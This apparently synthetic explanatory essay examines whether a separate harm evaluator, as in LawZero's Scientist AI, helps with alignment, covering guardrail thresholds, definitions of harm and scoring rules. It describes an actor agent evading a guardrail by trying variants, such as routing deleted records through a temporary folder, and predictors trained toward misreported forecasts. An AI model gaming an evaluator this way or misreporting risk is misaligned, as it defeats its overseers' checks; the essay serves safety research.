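# Is it progress to move the alignment problem into a separate harm evaluator?

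## The proposal, the objection and the reply

An AI agent is a system that takes actions to complete a task, such as writing and running code, sending messages or spending money, and chooses each action based on the result of the last. The alignment problem is how to get such a system to do what people want. Much of the difficulty is in value specification, which means stating what people want, or want to avoid, precisely enough for a machine to apply it. Nobody has managed this for the whole range of things a capable agent might do.

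Some proposals assume that an agent's goals will be imperfect and add a second system, a harm evaluator, to check its actions. The agent, or actor, proposes actions. The evaluator pursues no task of its own and only estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause a specified harm. If the estimate is too high, the action does not go ahead. The most developed version is Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the non-profit research organisation he launched to build it. Critics object that someone still has to define harm for the evaluator, so the design moves the hard problem without solving it.

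### What a short-sighted agent misses

The standard worry about capable agents is that almost any long-term goal gives them a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help with nearly everything else. An obvious remedy is to limit how far ahead the agent plans. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) defines an agent that plans only N steps ahead but acts indefinitely. Such an agent never invests in a capability that would take more than N steps to pay off, which makes its actions easier for a human overseer to interpret. Joseph Carlsmith adds, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), that a short-sighted agent seems more likely to give up a kind of power once it has finished using it.

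The remedy has two drawbacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a naive version may produce agents that cannot plan for the long term at all, and Carlsmith expects people to want agents that can, for work such as running factories. The second drawback follows from the construction itself, because the horizon that rules out long-term scheming also means the agent's plan gives no weight to harm that arrives after step N.

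In an invented case, a company asks a software agent to speed up a slow customer database. The agent finds that nobody has opened most of the records in years, and it proposes a patch that deletes every customer record older than seven years. The tests pass and the queries run faster. Fourteen months later, a former customer disputes a bill, and the company can no longer show what the customer bought. The agent could cause this without any malicious intent if it planned only a week ahead. The deletion is not plainly wrong either, because privacy law may require the company to delete some of those records.

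### From proposed action to verdict

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) list several ways to make an agent less dangerous, including a short planning horizon, narrower knowledge and fewer permitted actions. They then use a separate system to supply the foresight that a short-horizon agent would lack. This system checks the agent's proposals for harm in the short or long term.

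1. The actor writes the patch and submits it with its context: the code, the purpose of the database, the other programs that read from it. The patch does not run yet.
2. The harm evaluator estimates the probability of the specified harm if the patch does run. The harm might be "the company loses records that somebody still needs".
3. The guardrail, a rule in ordinary code, compares that estimate with a threshold that people have chosen.
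4. Below the threshold, the patch runs. Above it, a fallback takes over: a simpler system with tighter limits does the job, or a person decides.

The second step also requires interpretation, because "still needs" could mean needed by law, by the customer or by some forgotten program. Bengio and colleagues want the evaluator to consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them. This protects against a convenient misreading. But each extra interpretation can raise that probability and never lower it, so a longer list will also produce more false alarms, meaning safe actions that the evaluator judges harmful.

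The threshold has changed between versions of the design. In 2025 it was a plain limit on the estimated probability of harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, measure the risk against the risk of holding back. They write the rule for a system that releases answers to questions. Carried over to actions, with "hold back" standing for some cautious default, it blocks whenever

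logit P(harm | act) − logit P(harm | hold back) ≥ α,

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) and the designers choose α. Suppose α is 1, so that the guardrail tolerates any action that multiplies the odds of harm by less than about 2.7. If the patch would raise the probability of losing needed records from 0.5% to 3%, the difference is about 1.8 and the guardrail blocks it. If the rise is from 0.5% to 0.6%, the difference is about 0.2 and the patch runs.

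The scale is relative, so it gives odd results when the background risk is already high. An action that raises the probability of harm from 50% to 70% scores only 0.85 and would pass. A deployed guardrail would probably need the plain 2025 limit as well. The 2026 paper notes that its rule also assumes that holding back is the safe choice. This is usually true for the patch, because the old records stay where they are, but not once a legal deadline for deleting them has passed.

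LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* applies the same rule to the predictor's own answers. In its example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing this figure, the system estimates the probability that doing so would lead to an outcome its designers have marked as harmful, and compares it with the probability if it releases nothing. The estimated probability of harm from releasing the figure is 30%, which is far too high for a toxin, so the user gets a symbol that means "no prediction".

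### Scientist AI

An evaluator has to be fairly clever itself to foresee the effects of a clever plan, and Bengio and colleagues require it to be at least as capable as the actor it guards. But the evaluator is there because capable systems are hard to trust, so we need a reason to think it would be safer than the actor.

LawZero's answer rests on an account of agency in *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send email and run code. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it favours winning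 over losing. A classifier that merely fits its data lacks it, but acquires a preference if its designers give one class double weight.

In 2025 Bengio and his co-authors held that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to pose the dangers of lost control, so removing any one would deal with most of the risk. The milder claim in the 2026 overview is that removing one reduces the risk substantially. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, restricts the affordances to giving probabilities, and is meant to have no goal-directedness. Restricting the affordances is probably the weaker protection, because a probability that determines whether a patch runs still has real influence over the company's database. Safety therefore depends mostly on the absence of goals.

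The design has two parts, whose names vary from paper to paper. A generator proposes hypotheses and explanations, and an estimator assigns probabilities to them. Fornasiere and colleagues hold only the estimator to a strict standard of neutrality. They argue that a self-serving argument from the generator does little damage if the estimator weighs it impartially. The estimator's target is the posterior, the probabilities that a prior and data imply under Bayes' rule. This means averaging over rival explanations instead of picking one. Suppose "no program reads this table" and "a quarterly job reads this table" are equally probable given the evidence. If deleting the table does harm with probability 0 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, the estimate should be 0.45.

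Two features of the training are supposed to keep goals out of the estimator. First, because most text comes from people who wanted something when they wrote it, the designers rewrite ordinary text as a record of who said what, and leave the estimator to infer whether the claims are true. A comment in the company's code that reads "safe to delete, nobody uses this" would be recorded only as something a programmer wrote. Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*, compares the result to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. Second, the training is consequence-invariant, which means that it never rewards or selects the estimator for the real-world effects of its predictions.

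Any goals the complete system needs are written in the scaffold, ordinary code that people can read and that decides what to ask the predictor and what to do with its answers. This separation between the goals and the predictor depends on who writes the code. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then carrying out the answer.

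Much of this is still a plan. The July 2026 paper states what rewriting the data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. For the near term, the 2025 paper proposes adapting an existing language model as the guardrail, and The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero's immediate goal as a tool that attaches to other companies' models. Existing language models are trained to imitate human text, which the full design tries to avoid, so the success or failure of either version would be weak evidence about the other.

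### The same argument in 2012

The hope of getting the benefits of a powerful AI from its answers alone is older than LawZero. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle AI", a system that affects the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, partly because people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues, who place their own design in this tradition, give the example of an oracle that maximises its long-run accuracy, which it might do by making the world more predictable. The 2026 paper distinguishes its approach from the older work, much of which asked how to contain a finished superintelligence. It proposes training the system so that it is unlikely to develop preferences in the first place.

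Also in 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a related idea, "tool AI", to the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the user to drive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied that the analogy obscures the difficulty. A route planner can rank routes by travel time. A system that searches for ways to cure a disease must also rank its plans by something, and no reader can check every consequence of the top-ranked plan. Part of this reply does not apply to a harm evaluator, which scores plans from elsewhere and does not search for its own, but somebody must still say which consequences matter.

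### The relocation objection

The strongest form of the objection starts from something the designers themselves believe. Bengio and colleagues argue that people cannot simply give an agent a safe goal, because it appears impossible to state formally where acceptable conduct ends without going through every case. They compare the task to drafting laws, where anyone with a motive will look for loopholes. But a harm evaluator also relies on a description of the harm it is to predict, and the actor has a motive to find loopholes in that description. It will try plans, or learn from past refusals, until some plan passes. This search pressure pushes the actor towards whatever the description leaves out or the evaluator underestimates. The description therefore has to withstand the same pressure that would have made the actor's own goal unsafe. If people could write a description that good, they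 could give it to the actor and would not need the evaluator.

In the database case, suppose the guardrail blocks the patch that deletes old records. The actor's next patch moves the records to a temporary folder, which a separate cleaning job empties every Sunday. The new patch itself contains no deletion. The actor need not have planned to deceive anyone, since this may just be the first variant the guardrail allowed.

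Bengio and colleagues concede much of this. They write that people have to choose the harmful event, and that choosing one that could withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They answer that the choice need not be perfect, because in their framework it affects only the deployed guardrail and the analysis of the system. That is a reason to think a poor description of the harmful event would leave the predictor honest. It is less reassuring about the database, because only the guardrail protects the records from the actor.

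### What the reply claims

A defender of the design can accept all of this and still argue that the alignment problem is easier to solve in a separate harm evaluator. That reply contains three separate claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

A predictor may have no incentive to deceive. An actor with a slightly wrong goal can have a reason to hide it, since its overseers would change the goal if they knew. An evaluator with no stake in any outcome would have no such reason. Given a bad description of harm, it might give the temporary-folder patch a low score, but it would still answer accurately if asked directly what happens to the folder on Sunday. This argument depends on whether training can produce a system without a stake.

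An evaluator is also supposed to be easier to inspect and retrain. The generator has to express its reasoning as causal claims in natural language, so an estimate might rest on the line "no scheduled job touches this folder", which an engineer could check in a minute. Fornasiere and colleagues expect this to make any hidden goals harder to conceal, but they do not present that as a finding. When the evaluator makes a mistake, its developers can add what happened to the data for a later training run. Inspection has a weakness, which Bengio and colleagues accept, in that the network could hold beliefs that its stated explanations do not express.

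The last claim is that people can test the evaluator separately from the actor. To find out whether an agent would do something terrible, people have to give it the chance or a convincing imitation of one, but they can test an evaluator by asking it questions. The company could run it on ten years of old patches with known results and count the misses (harmful patches it judged safe) and the false alarms. Bengio and colleagues suggest further checks, such as whether an estimate stays the same when the question is paraphrased or translated. Such tests leave out search pressure, because nobody wrote those old patches to get past this evaluator.

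### What would count as progress

Moving the alignment problem into a separate harm evaluator helps if it reduces the total difficulty. The two-system design needs a description of harm, a predictor with no stake in the outcome, accurate estimates, and estimates that stay accurate when an actor searches for gaps in them. The fair comparison is between the difficulty of meeting all these requirements and the difficulty of making the actor equally safe by itself. An easier description of harm would be no gain if the other requirements added more difficulty than it removed.

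A second way to succeed is to make failures in the description of harm easier to notice and repair, even if the description itself is no better. We would then measure how long a miss goes undetected and how much of the damage people can still undo. This standard is lower, but some damage, such as the loss of records that had no backup, can't be undone however quickly people find the cause.

Both comparisons have to hold usefulness fixed, since an evaluator that blocks every patch never misses a harmful one. For the company, progress would mean losing fewer needed records while accepting as many good patches as before, or losing just as many but discovering the losses while the backups still exist. If the actor only learns to write patches that pass the evaluator, and records keep disappearing at the old rate, the company has added a second system without solving the problem.

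## What a harm evaluator still needs to be told about human values

A description of harm can leave out most of what people value. Anyone who gives the database agent a complete goal has to decide how much faster queries and customer privacy are worth, and how to trade one for the other in every situation the agent might create. A description of harm only has to identify the outcomes bad enough to stop a patch, without ranking the acceptable outcomes or the unacceptable ones.

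Designers who are unsure whether an outcome counts as harm can include it in the description of harm and accept more false alarms. Widening a goal in the same way is dangerous, because an agent that pursues too broad a description of "good" may bring about one of the bad outcomes it includes. For example, "any patch that leads to the loss of a customer record" is a crude description of harm that covers both the original deletion and the trick with the temporary folder, but it also covers the deletions that privacy law requires.

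Bengio and colleagues give some examples of H, their symbol for the harmful event. In one, the system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, perhaps by copying itself to an outside server. In another, economic, computing or political resources have become concentrated in one actor beyond a specified threshold. A third is severe mental-health harm to N chatbot users who were healthy at the start. Somebody must still decide what counts as "meaningfully", where the threshold lies and how large N is. The definition of "meaningfully" hardly matters if the system secretly copies itself, because almost nobody would accept that, but the resource threshold matters a good deal because every successful company concentrates some resources.

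Naming harms saves designers the most work when people would refuse to accept the harm in exchange for any available benefit. Most of what a working agent does involves no such harm. Deleting old records, for example, has benefits and drawbacks that the designers still have to weigh against each other.

### Harm compared with what?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an allergic reaction. Both give an 80% survival rate, yet doctors prefer treatment 1 because nobody dies of it. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived untreated. If the allergy is independent of the ability to recover unaided, these patients make up 0.5 ×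 0.2 = 10% of the total.

The paper turns this preference into a definition. Choose a default action, such as giving no treatment. The expected harm of an action is then

E[max(0, U(default) − U(action))],

where U measures how well off the person ends up. The maximum means that only the cases in which the person would have done better under the default add to the total. Expected benefit is the mirror image, and benefit minus harm equals the overall change in expected well-being. Counting survival as 1 and death as 0, treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. The net gain is 0.3 either way, so anyone who looks only at the net gain cannot tell the treatments apart.

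Richens and colleagues therefore subtract an extra penalty, λ times the harm. This makes treatment 1 the better choice for any positive λ. If treatment 1 is unavailable, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and doing nothing scores 0.5. With λ above 3, the doctor would leave patients untreated, and half of them would die, even though treatment 2 would save four in five. The definition of harm doesn't determine λ, which expresses how much worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one.

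The guardrail rule in the 2026 Scientist AI paper has the same limitation as the net gain, because it depends only on the change in the probability of H. If H is "the patient dies", both treatments lower that probability from 0.5 to 0.2, and both pass. To stop treatment 2, the designers would have to write something like "the patient dies and would have lived untreated". They can do so because H is a sentence in ordinary language, but the probability is then harder to estimate. Nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated, so outcome statistics alone cannot determine the probability, and the evaluator also needs a correct causal model of why patients recover.

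Whether an omission counts as harm usually depends on the default action it is compared with. Suppose clinical guidelines call for a treatment, a doctor does nothing, and the patient dies. The doctor did no harm compared with no treatment, since that is what the patient got, but the expected harm is positive compared with following the guidelines. If a passer-by with no duty of care had done nothing instead, Richens and colleagues would take no treatment as the natural default and conclude that the passer-by failed to help but did no harm. The two cases differ only in the duty of care, so someone has to tell the evaluator who owes what to whom.

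A guardrail that always uses "hold back" as its baseline cannot detect omissions, because holding back adds no risk relative to itself. If the database agent is responsible for renewing a backup contract and lets it lapse, the guardrail has no proposal to check and no excess risk to measure. Bengio and colleagues accept that a guardrail for agents needs some conservative default action or policy, but they leave open what it should be. For the backup contract, the default would have to be "renew", and in general it would have to be a list of the agent's duties.

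In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm relative to a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it leaves that person below the default level and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. For example, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and the waiter ends up below the default level, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip. They likewise treat the dispute over euthanasia as a disagreement about which default is right. They offer no general method for choosing the default and regard that flexibility as a strength.

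Beckers and colleagues thought a rare allergic reaction was evidence against Richens and colleagues' account of harm. A doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient reacts badly. If prescribing that drug is the default action, the account implies that the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that the natural default here is no treatment, and that with this default their account also implies that the doctor did harm. The reply works, but only because someone who already knew the right verdict chose the default.

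The two accounts also disagree about another case, whichever default action one picks. A soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer swims out, and another will shoot him if the officer stays. The officer stays, and the soldier dies. Richens and colleagues, who devised the case, hold that the officer did no harm, because the soldier would have died either way. Beckers and colleagues use a test of causation that lets one hold other facts as they actually were, including that the first sharpshooter never fired. With that fact held fixed, a rescue would have succeeded, so by their definition the officer harmed the soldier.

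Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. If we judge harm only by comparing the outcome with what would otherwise have happened, the bombing did no harm, which looks wrong. Richens and colleagues can handle such cases by counting only some of the causal routes from action to outcome, but Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the analyst choose the routes that give the desired answer.

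Blocking a patch protects nothing if the records would be lost anyway, so the plain comparison seems more useful for a guardrail. But it can fail if the company runs two agents and each proposes to delete the same table. Neither deletion adds harm if the other is about to happen, so an evaluator that judges them one at a time could approve both. The designers would need to tell it to judge the proposals together, or not to excuse a deletion because another agent is expected to make it.

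A harm judgment also depends on which alternatives are considered. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Doing nothing would have injured him more. Bob says that he could have avoided both if the car had alerted him. If the only options were the fence and the crash, the manufacturer can argue that the fence was the less harmful one. If an alert was a real option and Bob is right about his driving, that defence fails. Similarly, the company whose patch deletes old records could have moved them to cheap storage. An evaluator that compares each patch only with doing nothing will not consider that option.

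### Slow harm and harm spread over many people

The former customer in the database case disputed the bill fourteen months after the deletion. If H is "the company loses records that somebody turns out to need within a year", the evaluator could estimate H accurately and still miss the damage. A longer period catches more harm but requires less certain forecasts. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) takes the problem further by imagining an AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2000. The invention might have looked entirely acceptable by the standards of the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, whether the invention was harmful would depend on when we stopped counting its effects.

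Small risks also add up. Suppose twenty patches each raise the log-odds of losing needed records by 0.2. Each patch passes a per-patch limit of 1, but together they raise the log-odds by 4, which takes a probability of 0.5% to about 22%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the risk from the whole deployment, and suggest that each decision could use part of a fixed budget. They call the size of that limit a normative choice.

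Harm can also be spread across many people, with each losing only a little. A patch might delay ten thousand customers by a few minutes each, or destroy the evidence one customer needs to keep a house. Beckers and colleagues doubt that adding up individual harms, weighted by their probabilities, is always the right way to compare such cases. The evaluator can forecast how many people will lose what, but it still needs a rule for combining those losses, and people disagree about that rule even when they agree on every forecast.

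### How imperfect can H be?

All these choices end up in H or in the rule that uses it. Bengio and colleagues defended this by arguing that H need not withstand optimisation, because only the guardrail and the analysis depend on it.

This mostly holds as a defence of the predictor. For any event the designers name, the safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor whose guarded use would raise the odds of that event too much. The predictor's target does not depend on H, so a poorly specified H creates no incentive for dishonest answers. H is also easier to fix than an actor that has learned a bad goal. The designers can replace one sentence with a better one, whereas the actor needs retraining and may resist it.

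H plays a slightly larger role than this defence implies. In the same paper, training must give a minimum weight to questions about whether released predictions would bring about H. The description of harm therefore influences what the predictor practises on, but not which answers earn credit. If the designers notice a new kind of harm after training, they can quickly add it to H, but the predictor may have had little practice at forecasting it.

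The reply is much weaker as a defence of the people and records that the guardrail protects. The theorem covers only the harm specified by H. Bengio and colleagues note that if the system's outputs cannot influence H at all, its measured risk is zero and no predictor counts as dangerous. A system can therefore get a perfect safety score because H specifies the wrong event. If the company defines harm as losing records that the law requires it to keep, the evaluator accurately reports a 1% risk for the deletion patch, and the patch runs and deletes the customer's bill.

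How much a gap in H matters depends on how the actor produces its patches. If it writes them without regard to H and only makes ordinary mistakes, an H that covers nine in ten harmful patches prevents most of the damage and is good enough. If it tries variants until one passes, the variants that pass will tend to come from the uncovered tenth. The designers would then do better to make H too broad and accept that it will block some harmless patches.

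### Moral claims as records of who said what

Scientist AI does not promise that a predictor trained on enough human writing would learn what really matters and fill the gaps itself. The designers treat a contested moral claim in its data like any other unverified statement, so "torture is wrong" becomes "A said 'torture is wrong'". That second sentence is true or false whatever one thinks about the nature of ethics, so they can train the predictor without first choosing a moral theory. Bengio and colleagues add that even if moral claims have truth values, the predictor is not guaranteed to converge on the moral truth. They limit their case for its accuracy to claims that are determinately true or false.

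The predictor can still make many useful forecasts about values, such as how many customers would object to a deletion, how a court would rule, or what the company's ethics board would write. But it cannot determine whose view should count. Suppose some of the old records are medical notes, which most patients want erased and a group of researchers wants to keep. The predictor might assign a 90% probability to the patients objecting if the company keeps the notes, and the same to the researchers objecting if it deletes them. Both forecasts could be correct, and the company would still have to decide which objection describes a harm.

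The designers must also choose how the training method treats ethical claims. Whenever somebody asserts a claim, the predictor must consider, as part of its explanation, whether the claim is true. This is the right approach for the programmer's comment "nobody uses this table". For "deleting these notes would be unfair", the designers can either treat the sentence as an expression of preference, which leaves no truth to estimate, or treat it as a claim about the world and accept a probability that comes with no guarantee. Recording who said what is neutral between these views of ethics, but asking the predictor whether the deletion is unfair and letting the answer block a patch is not.

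It is probably better to leave the decision with people. An engineer can check a forecast that 400 customers will complain by waiting to see whether they do, but has no comparable way to check a verdict about fairness.

### Three readings of "harm"

Even an agreed description can have several meanings. Suppose H is "the company loses records that somebody still needs". The evaluator considers three readings of "needs" and gives each a weight, which is its estimate of the probability that the designers meant that reading. It then estimates the probability that the patch does harm under each reading. The figures are invented.

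| Who needs the record | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator, by law | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| A customer, in some later dispute | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Another program that reads the table | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The weighted average is 0.056, and the worst case, from the reading about customers, is 0.20. If the guardrail blocks anything above 0.10, it allows the patch when it uses the average and blocks it when it uses the worst case. The facts are the same either way and the evaluator has made no mistake, so the outcome depends only on which rule the designers wrote.

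LawZero's papers lead to different results here. The 2025 test counts a violation of any plausible reading, which gives a probability between 0.20 and 0.26, depending on how much the three kinds of harm overlap, so it blocks the patch. In the 2026 paper, doubt about what H means becomes part of the predictor's overall uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues expect a dangerous reading to push the estimate towards blocking, and it does, but only in proportion to its weight. A reading with a weight of 0.08 cannot push the average past 0.10 by itself, even if the patch is certain to do harm under that reading. In the table, the customer reading would need a weight of about 0.44 for the average to reach the threshold, if the other two readings kept their relative weights.

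Averaging makes sense when the evaluator is uncertain about facts. If it does not know whether a quarterly job reads the table, the evidence should set the weights, and more evidence should improve them. When the evaluator is uncertain what "needs" means, evidence of what people usually mean by the word is a reasonable guide to what the designers had in mind, but a poor guide to whose needs the company ought to protect. If most people who write about data retention are thinking of regulators, the evaluator will give customers a low weight regardless of how much they stand to lose.

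The worst-case rule has the opposite weakness. If the designers add a fourth reading on which every record is needed by someone, the guardrail will block every deletion. They then have to decide how plausible a reading must be before it can block an action, and that cut-off plays much the same role as the weights did. (Choosing between rival theories of how the world works raises a similar problem, and mathematical results about cautious predictors bear on it.) A more modest option is to show the three numbers to a person whenever the two rules give different results. An engineer who sees 0.20 beside "a customer, in some later dispute" can tell what the disagreement is about, which would not be clear from 0.056 or a bare refusal.

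### Does a language model already know what harm is?

The designers may not have to write all of this down. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, was already fairly good at telling valuable outcomes from bad ones. He was responding to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky had used a wish to illustrate how hard it is to specify values. You ask a magical device to move your mother away from the centre of a burning building, and it throws her out, because the wish left out everything else you wanted for her. A language model asked to rescue someone's mother would not make that mistake.

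Barnett thinks GPT-4 came close to providing a function that takes a description of an outcome and gives people a legible judgement of it, about as good as an average person's. This is a stronger claim than that AI understands human values, since a model could understand them perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. He quotes earlier MIRI writing to show that its researchers expected such a function to be hard to build, including a 2016 paper in which Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

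According to Barnett's summary of the reply from Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger, the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, not to understand them. On this view, a model can answer ethical questions well without caring about those values. Soares has said that most of the problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal, and only a little of it is choosing the goal. Barnett agrees that GPT-4 does not show that an AI would care about human values, but he maintains that MIRI used to treat specifying them as a serious difficulty of its own, and that this difficulty has shrunk.

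Who is right about the history matters little for a harm evaluator, because the evaluator only has to judge well and report its judgement, and ordinary code does the rest. If the hard part is making an AI care, this design avoids it, at least for the evaluator. MIRI's reply to Barnett is therefore a better objection to building a benevolent agent than to building an evaluator. But the actor still doesn't care, and it now has an interest in the evaluator's judgements. An evaluator that gives sensible answers about outcomes people have already thought of may also give poor ones about the strange outcomes that a strong search finds.

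If Barnett is right, the designers could also define H as "most people who understood the consequences would object" instead of writing a long list of harms. Scientist AI could then forecast people's objections without taking a position on ethics. An average person's standard is high enough to rule out throwing anyone's mother out of a building. It is less helpful with the medical notes, where average people disagree, and the designers would still have to set λ and choose between the average and the worst case.

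Barnett's function also starts from a description of the outcome, whereas an evaluator has to forecast the outcome first. The difficulty in the billing dispute was to foresee it from a patch about slow queries. Seeing that it would be bad to lose the evidence took no moral insight, so better moral judgement would not have saved those records. The model must also still meet Barnett's own condition that it not lie or stay silent, and sensible answers to ethical questions are only weak evidence that it does.

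### A fixed description in a changing world

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that no fixed encoding of values will keep a capable and autonomous system aligned. The argument combines three problems from philosophy. First, facts about what people choose do not determine what they ought to choose. Second, values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single scale can rank every outcome correctly. Third, a powerful system changes the world in ways that alter what the words in its instructions mean. Spizzirri also argues that the usual remedies undermine one another. For example, collecting more data about people's choices does not help if those choices express conflicting values.

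A harm evaluator avoids some of this problem because it does not have to derive an "ought" from data. People supply the "ought" when they write H. Spizzirri would probably say this relocates the problem, as he says of methods that assume people have a utility function and then estimate it. But the new location matters, because a sentence that named people wrote and signed is easier to dispute than a preference hidden in training data. Similarly, Großmann finds it more plausible to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process than to assume one correct set of values, but says this moves the problem to defining a fair process.

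The lack of a common measure is also less of a problem for setting limits than for ranking. The company can keep separate limits for lost evidence and for breaches of privacy without deciding how many of one equal one of the other. This works until every option crosses some limit. If the legal deadline for deleting a record arrives during a lawsuit in which it is evidence, both keeping and deleting it are harms on the list, and someone has to choose between them.

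The problem of changing meanings applies fully to an evaluator. In Spizzirri's example of consent, an assistant learns to get a user's approval before it acts, and later becomes so trusted that users approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still follows the rule, but approval no longer protects what it used to. The same could happen with the database if the actor begins replacing old records with accurate summaries. When the designers wrote H, they had no reason to decide whether the company has lost a record if its summary survives. Großmann adds that AI systems may shift the norms by which people judge them. If customers get used to summaries, fewer will object to losing the originals, and a forecast of objections will fall even though a court would still want the original bill.

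Spizzirri's conclusion is narrower than his title might suggest. He does not claim to prove that every fixed encoding must fail. The trap applies when a specification stops being revised, and even then he accepts that the specification is often adequate for a limited tool under outside supervision. An evaluator for database patches easily fits that exception. An evaluator that guards a general agent is harder to classify because, although it may be a limited tool itself, the agent keeps changing the world that H describes.

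The remedy is to keep revising H, which is easier with a separate evaluator than with a goal trained into an agent. Großmann argues that people should judge a system against a target they fixed in advance, since otherwise any bad result can count as misalignment after the fact. A company can revise H and still have a fixed target if it dates each version, judges every patch by the version in force at the time, and makes changes only in new versions. It also has to decide who makes those changes. If the team that wants its patches accepted also edits H, every blocked patch gives it a reason to narrow H, and after a year of such edits H may permit most of what the actor originally tried to do.

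## Theory: whether a predictor has any reason to deceive

Even a careful description of harm, H, doesn't protect anyone if the evaluator misreports the risk. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance that the deletion patch loses a needed record, but the evaluator reports 1%. The guardrail then lets the patch run.

A predictor has a reason to deceive, in the sense used here, if its training favours reports that differ from what its evidence supports, whether or not it has motives. Training can also favour reports that push the world towards some outcome. This is a separate problem, because a predictor can steer events even when all its forecasts are accurate.

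### Scoring rules

A scoring rule marks a probability forecast once the outcome is in. The rule is proper if forecasters can never expect a better mark by reporting something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report makes the expected mark worse. Squared error is a simple example, with lower marks being better. Count the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects an error of

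q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when p = q. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is. If an evaluator's actual estimate is 20%, reporting 1% gives an expected error of 0.196, compared with 0.160 for the honest report. Another strictly proper rule takes the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this is, apart from its sign, the loss developers use to train language models on text.

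### When the forecast changes the outcome

This reasoning holds q fixed while p varies. A performative prediction changes the outcome it is about, so q depends on p. Suppose that announcing 0.5 makes an event happen half the time, while announcing 0.95 makes it happen 95% of the time. Both forecasts are honest. But the expected squared error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the first and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second, so training on the results of deployed predictions favours the second. If announcing 0.05 made the event happen 5% of the time, that forecast would also score 0.0475. The rule rewards predictable outcomes, whether or not they are good. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that every strictly proper rule gives better expected scores when outcomes are closer to certain, and that a dead human is more predictable than a live one.

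The best-scoring report may also be false. Suppose the honest forecast for some harm is 30%, and raising the announced forecast by ten percentage points raises the real probability by two. Under squared error, the best-scoring report is then about 23%, although the harm will happen about 29% of the time. The forecaster scores slightly better by understating the risk, because the lower announcement makes the harm rarer and so more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, and that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring report is almost never honest. For squared error and two outcomes, they show that the gap between the report and the true probability is at most half the strength of the influence, or ten percentage points in this example.

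They also look for better scoring rules. With two outcomes, a rule can make the gap as small as desired, but the importance of accuracy then varies enormously with the forecast probability. Accuracy might matter far more near two thirds than near a half, for example. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. A harm evaluator usually needs only two outcomes, harm and no harm, so it could in principle use such a rule. But where several honest forecasts exist, the rule still favours the highest or the lowest.

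Hudson's main example is a harm evaluator with a threshold. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No honest forecast exists, because any number up to 70% leads to a death rate of 90% and any higher number leads to a rate of 20%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care and 90% of them die. The expected squared error of that forecast is 0.13, against 0.41 for one just above the threshold.

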